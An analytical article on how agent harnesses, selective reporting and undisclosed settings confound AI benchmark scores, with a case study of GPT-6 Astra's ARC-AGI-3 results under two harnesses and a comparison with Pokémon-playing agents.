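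Teams can also run a system several times and publish the best result. Suppose every attempt at every task has a 60% chance of success. On a benchmark with 50 tasks and one attempt at each, a team that publishes the best of five runs will report about 68% on average. With 445 attempts per run, as on Terminal-Bench, the average falls to about 63%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because agents reliably pass some tasks and fail others. Requiring many attempts limits this bias but doesn't correct for uneven tuning.

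### Accuracy for the price

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Its organisers ran the tests themselves, which removes some of the selection. The data cover 18 models, and most benchmarks have two harnesses, a general one and one built for that benchmark.

The researchers first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run. These explained about 52% of the variation in scores, adjusted for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. The result was similar when the researchers added both, whichever they added first.

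This result concerns accuracy at a given price, so it doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models for accuracy itself. If better models cost more to run, the analysis attributed part of their advantage to price before it considered which model was used. Hardy and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard without holding price constant and found about even odds on whether models or harnesses varied more in overall performance. However, they found an 84% probability that harnesses differed more than models in which tasks they helped to solve.

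Gundlach and colleagues also report that a specialised harness can reach the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that prices fall about tenfold a year at fixed performance, so this saving would equal two years of progress. But it is the extreme case, and it comes from comparing the best results in each harness at a given accuracy. Those results may come from different models.

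The post describes itself as a first pass and names several limits. Nearly every comparison uses the same general harness as its baseline, and a weaker baseline would make the other harnesses look better. The specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and readers cannot tell from the data which of their parts helped. The analysis also has a small selection problem, because when a model had runs at two reasoning settings in the same harness, the researchers usually kept the more accurate one. This gave some models two chances at a good score.

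### The case that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang and colleagues, argues that on long tasks, the harness often determines performance more than the choice among leading models of similar strength. It supports this with a theoretical argument, figures from other sources and an experiment.

The argument treats the harness as a controller, as a thermostat is for a heater. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out, observes the result and selects what the model sees next. Success on a long task therefore depends on the harness keeping the relevant information and reporting errors promptly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that how well a system responds to errors depends on the harness and does not improve with a better model. That goes too far, because the model still has to interpret the error message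 and choose a remedy. The argument explains how a bad harness can limit what a good model achieves, but measurements are needed to show whether the harness or the model matters more.

The second-hand figures vary in quality. Several come from companies describing improvements to their own products. In the paper's table of gains, one entry gives a final score of 76.4% but no starting score, and another gives only a roughly tenfold improvement.

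Results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, are more useful. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness (55.4% versus 45.9%). But a narrow spread is likely when only leading models are compared, and Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models.

The paper also cites large differences between harnesses on a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Changing the harness therefore shifted each model's score by 34 points, more than the 22-point gap between the models. But that gap was the same in both harnesses, so a large harness effect does not by itself make a comparison within one harness misleading.

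The experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence. They ran three models in three harnesses, twice each, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness did not retry failed tool calls or shorten the history. The improved harness did both, and the full harness also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
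| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. All three models used fewer tokens in the full harness than in the minimal one, so a bigger token budget does not explain the full harness's gains. The ratio is large partly because the researchers picked models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed widely. Without the minimal harness, the ratio falls to 3.3. The paper also reports six reversals in the order of two models, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

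The harness can therefore have a larger effect than the model when the models are nearly equal, but this does not always hold, even for strong models. In Harness-Bench, the harness and the model had similar effects when two outlying models were excluded.

The case for disclosure holds without the stronger claim, because a five-point harness effect could account for the whole gap between two models that score three points apart.

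### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

If a new harness lowers every model's score equally, the ranking stays the same. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings stay stable when the harness changes, even when scores become hard to predict. However, the study did not test whether model rankings can be trusted whatever the harness.

Ndzomga wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by running fewer tasks. The method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails are of little use for comparing agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. To test whether such shortcuts work for unfamiliar harnesses, Ndzomga chose tasks using agents from all harnesses but one, then tried to predict the full-benchmark results of agents in the remaining harness.

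With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in the actual scores.

Both rankings in this test contain the same agents in the same harnesses. If moving Claude to another harness drops it from first place to fifth, it can drop on both the short benchmark and the full one, and the correlation between the rankings will stay high. The study shows that fewer tasks can rank complete agents well, but not that models keep their order when the harness changes. Running half the tasks could still help answer that question, because it leaves money to test more harnesses.

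Gundlach and colleagues compared models across harnesses. On the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, rankings were largely the same in both harnesses. On GAIA, a pair of models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order across harnesses. On CORE-Bench, the rankings in the benchmark's own harness and in Claude Code were negatively correlated.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each benchmark would rank models if someone repeated the evaluation with other tasks and harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models and from 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most 0.10, because more tasks cannot average out the advantage a harness gives certain models.

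Of the nine benchmarks analyzed, CORE-Bench had the most consistent model rankings across harnesses, which seems to contradict the negative correlation. The results probably differ because the analysis covered 34 model configurations of widely varying strength, while the comparison with Claude Code covered only Claude models. A harness can easily reorder a few similar models without putting a weak model ahead of a much stronger one.

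### What published papers leave out

Most academic papers that test language models never appear on a leaderboard. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that tested models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and could analyse the full text of 4,766 of them.

Their main result uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each of 12,668 papers, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

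The gap measures how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones. It does not measure how much a better harness would have helped, or show that a paper's conclusion would change with a newer model. Its size is also uncertain because most papers give no test date. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52, though these papers may not be typical.

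The full-text results are more directly relevant to harnesses. Of the papers that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had access to any. Of the papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Of all 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Papers that don't mention tools may often have used none, but readers have to guess. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

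The audit used a language model to extract these details, and half of the papers with full text were in medicine, so the rates may not hold for research on agents. The paper also contains a chart in which a score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine downgrades, such as removing tools. The chart is an illustration and should not be cited as a measured harness effect, because only three steps use direct measurements and each of those also changes the model.

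### What a paper should disclose

Each item in a report helps readers check for a particular confound.

| Item | Confound it exposes |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning setting | Two different models or settings under one name |
| Harness code, including prompts | Hints, trimmed history or a stopping rule that suits one model |
| Number of calls and retries | Extra chances to succeed |
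| Tokens and money | A larger budget |
| Tools available and how often they ran | Outside information or exact calculation credited to the model |
| Time limits and timeouts | Slowness mistaken for inability |
| Human help and reference material | Part of the problem solved in advance |
| Tuning effort and unpublished runs | Uneven tuning and selection of the best result |

Existing proposals cover different parts of this list. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist whose core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this takes about two sentences, which is short enough that researchers might do it but too short to describe an agent's harness.

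Zhang and colleagues propose a much fuller "harness card". It covers the running environment, tools, context, retries, logs, checks and permissions, including details such as how the harness shortens a long history. Guo and colleagues' survey proposes a similar but shorter list that adds token use. Neither requires reporting the number of runs behind a published score or the effort spent on tuning. The PACE framework's six resource measures would cover the budget, but not tuning.

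*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) proposes labeling each score with a single level. At L0, the harness handles every critical step. At L1, the harness handles the mechanical work, and the model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault. At L2, the model does everything, including writing and submitting the final records. The paper found that L0 hid differences between models, while at L2 bad decisions could be confused with clerical failures. The label is easy to report, but two harnesses at the same level can still have different prompts and budgets.

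*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* separates the model, the scaffold and the "world", meaning the workspace and knowledge available to the agent. It calls for the identity, policy, budget and trace of each system. Separating out the world is useful in mathematics, where someone may have split a problem into smaller goals or supplied a proof checker such as Lean. The paper audited public reports of AI systems solving open problems and found that they lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from this support, so it is unclear how much credit the model deserves even when the proof is correct.

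Disclosing the harness reveals confounds but does not remove them. If two harness cards differ in seven ways, a reader cannot tell which difference raised the score. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend either testing all models in one disclosed harness or running at least two models in two harnesses on the same tasks. They also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a team from picking the harness that favours its model. A public log of every full run, including unpublished ones, would make that choice visible.

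## A public case: ARC-AGI-3 scores under different harnesses

In September 2026, the organisers of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 published scores and costs for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The organisers and OpenAI had already disagreed in public about which kind of harness gives a fair score.

### Unfamiliar games and a score for efficiency

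ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The easy first level of each game teaches the basic rules, which later levels combine. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the rest hidden and uses 55 of them, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

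The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people. For each level the model completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 would get 1%. Later levels count for more. Testing on a level stops once the model has used five times the typical human number of moves.

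The score therefore differs greatly from the share of games solved. A model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of moves would score only 25%. The squaring also magnifies the effect of a harness. In this example, if better memory cuts the moves on a level from 20 to 10, the level's score quadruples.

### Why ARC Prize barred task-specific harnesses

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games at launch, 0.50%. A team at Duke University had built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves, so the full record does not have to fit in the prompt. On a variant of one public game, TR87, this harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

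ARC Prize concluded that engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games, and it excluded them from its official ranking. The rule covers harnesses built with knowledge of particular public games and those built for this type of game in general. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence without the human intelligence that went into the harness. To demonstrate an extreme case, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model.

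The Duke result is weaker evidence for the rule than it first appears. The paper lists the three games that the harness builders worked on, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them, so the harness seems to have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* nevertheless describes the 97.1% as coming from a "known" game and the 0% from an "unfamiliar" one. The replay harness is better evidence, because it shows that a high score on public games can come entirely from human work.

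The paper also infers from the 97.1% result that reading the grids is not what holds models back. This inference is convincing for the TR87 variant, where the model played well from the same kind of grid, but the BP35 result leaves the question open. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides some evidence that the grids do matter. It imitates the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official ranking, cleared every level. Some of the original logic is spatial and has no exact equivalent in text, so the text versions may also have been easier in other ways.

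### What the official harness discarded

The official ARC Prize test had a prompt, a loop and rules about what the model could see of its earlier work, though ARC Prize described it as using no harness. Those rules had a large effect on scores.

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find the causes of low scores. Its report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, attributes the failures to the models. For example, GPT-5.5 would name the right mechanism in a game but keep switching its guess about the kind of game between Tetris, Frogger and Pong. The report calls this a failure to compress observations into a theory.

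Two months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered a different explanation for similar behaviour in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such models write private reasoning before each reply. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only the moves and the brief notes in the model's replies. Suppose the model works out that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, then replies with a single key press. On the next turn it receives the key press and the new grid but not its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out the game again.

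Retained reasoning fixes this by keeping the private reasoning in the conversation, so the next call can start from the existing plan. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same setting in ChatGPT and Codex.

The official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 grids would reach that limit. By a later level, a model could have lost its record of the first level, which teaches the basic rules. OpenAI replaced this deletion with context compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long and continues from the summary. A rule can then be kept in one sentence, without the dozens of grids that revealed it.

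With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The model also wrote one sixth as many output tokens with both settings on, possibly because it no longer had to interpret the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI gave no score for either setting alone, so we don't know how much each contributed to the 25-point gain.

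The finding also casts doubt on the May analysis. The finding concerns a later model, so it does not prove that GPT-5.5 failed for the same reason. But a model that has to reinterpret the game at every move would look much like one that cannot settle on a theory, and someone reading the replays could not easily tell them apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% is the wrong baseline for the 38.3% because it came from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem. It compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had listed as the record a few days earlier, but the two results came from different harnesses and different games. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark says the semi-private games are harder, while its later testing policy says the public ones are.

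### One model, two harnesses, six levels of effort

The September results are much better evidence, because the foundation itself ran one model on the same games in both harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

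| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

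The effect of effort depends strongly on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness and 0.6 points in the Provider Adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum. A plausible reason is that the model has to rebuild much of its understanding on every turn in the Standard harness, and more effort helps it do so. If the harness keeps the earlier reasoning, the model needs only a little thought on each turn.

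Part of the interaction is a ceiling effect, because a model that scores 98.0% at low effort can gain at most two points from higher effort. Effort could therefore still matter in the Provider Adapter on harder games.

Extra compute cannot explain the higher scores. The most expensive run in the Provider Adapter cost less than the cheapest run in the Standard harness. ARC Prize also compared the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, including some on public games. The Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on these and ran about 3.66 times as fast. This comparison leaves out every game that the Standard harness failed to solve, but the costs in the table cover all the semi-private games and are also lower for the Provider Adapter.

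In the top two rows of the table, the Standard harness unexpectedly did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may also have contributed.

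The 61.5-point gain in the "none" row is also evidence about which feature of the Provider Adapter matters. If the setting really switches private reasoning off, there is no reasoning to retain, so the gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. Testing each feature separately would show which one matters.

### Whether the score came from the harness

News reports widely set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out, those figures come from different harnesses. The available scores for the two models are:

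| Model and games | Official or Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Constantin's title overcorrects, because the new model scored 55 points higher than the old one on the semi-private games without the provider's memory features. With those two features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, about 60 points below Astra. The games differed, but under ARC Prize's testing policy, public and semi-private scores are consistent only if they are within 15 points of each other, so the choice of games is unlikely to account for most of that gap. Reaching 99.9% took both a better model and a better harness. A semi-private score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Provider Adapter would fill the empty cell and show how much the harness's benefit depends on the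 model.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. Choosing what to remember is arguably part of the ability under test, and a model can be good at it. Astra, for example, invented a compact shorthand in its notes for object positions, control locations and plans several moves long. Outsiders can also read these notes, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

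OpenAI replies that a test should use a model's normal settings. Its models learn to reason privately and refer back to that reasoning later. A harness that deletes this reasoning measures how well a model performs without something it was trained to rely on. The same interface also affects models unequally, because a model that writes its reasoning in its visible replies loses less than one that keeps most of it private. The Decoder also asks whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

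OpenAI's argument gets some support from ARC Prize's stated aim of giving people and models the same test. Human players remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that keeps the model's reasoning is closer to the human test in that respect than one that discards it.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

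The disagreement is therefore mostly about the target quantity: the model under a minimal interface, or the model as its provider deploys it.

### Two labels and what they leave open

In its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize now recognises both harnesses and promises to report their results separately, with clear labels. This prevents the mistake over Astra only if the labels appear wherever the scores do. ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with one figure per model. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, scored without the provider's memory features, and 99.95% for GPT-6, reached only with the Provider Adapter. Readers who compare the two figures would repeat the original mistake, because the scores come from different harnesses.

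High scores have also made the benchmark less useful for ranking the best models. The same column gives 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 achieved its score with a provider adapter. Despite its faults, the Standard harness may still distinguish the best models, since Astra reached only 62.7% on it.

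The test can also change while its label stays the same. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. The foundation did not retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000. Since notes are the only memory the Standard harness guarantees, the new wording could have helped later models. Spending has also changed. The policy still caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more.

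The two labels do not cover code tools either. ARC Prize leaves these tools off by default and promises to declare any exception. Code tools could make a large difference to scores because only moves in the real game count. A model that writes its own simulation of a game can test hundreds of plans in it without making any moves that count.

Astra did something like this in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against the real game. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

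ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* collects self-reported results on the public games, many from systems that write code. Four of them show the range:

| System | Approach | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Existing agent harness with memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| DreamTeam | Six agent roles that build a shared model of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| baseline1 | One coding agent that writes and checks a Python model of the game | 99.0% | $400 |
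| Tycho | One long conversation per game, with a separate builder for the game model | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Neither access to code nor a large budget guarantees a good score. But these entries cannot show which harness is best, because the leaderboard's short descriptions do not name the model behind each one and the designers could study the public games in advance. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists other choices that the benchmark leaves to the harness, such as how many calls to make and whether the model requests one move at a time or a whole sequence, so two systems that both use code could differ in all of these.

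The foundation's own competition provides better evidence about new games, because it scores entries on games the contestants have never seen. ARC Prize (2026) describes the entries that led at the end of June. The winning team, Tufa Labs, had a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, play by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and it credited its gains to image input and better base models. The third-placed entry included a system for generating and rating several candidate moves, but its best run had that system switched off.

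Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the full competition with 72.56%. A system built for the benchmark can therefore do well on hidden games, which the two Duke results had left in doubt. The score does not separate the harness's contribution from the model's, because contestants can adapt both.

### The comparison with Pokémon

The same dispute arises over language models that play Pokémon. Some harnesses read the player's position and other facts directly from the game's memory, or gave the model a map. These harnesses acted as a nearly perfect perception module and did part of the navigation, so a model's progress was not evidence that it had understood the screen.

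Later runs removed that help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Anthropic reported the same for Claude Fable 5. These runs show that current models can finish the game from screenshots alone, but measuring how much the earlier harnesses contributed would require running one model with and without them. A vision-only harness still has to manage the model's memory over a very long game.

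OpenAI saw the contrast between the Pokémon FireRed result and the 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that something was wrong with the test. Familiarity could explain part of the gap, since models have probably read many Pokémon guides, while ARC-AGI-3's designers avoided resemblance to existing games. OpenAI counters that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training cutoff. However, that game is a sequel, and its cards have their effects written on them. The scoring also differs, because a Pokémon run counts as a success however many moves it takes, while ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted move and cuts off slow players.
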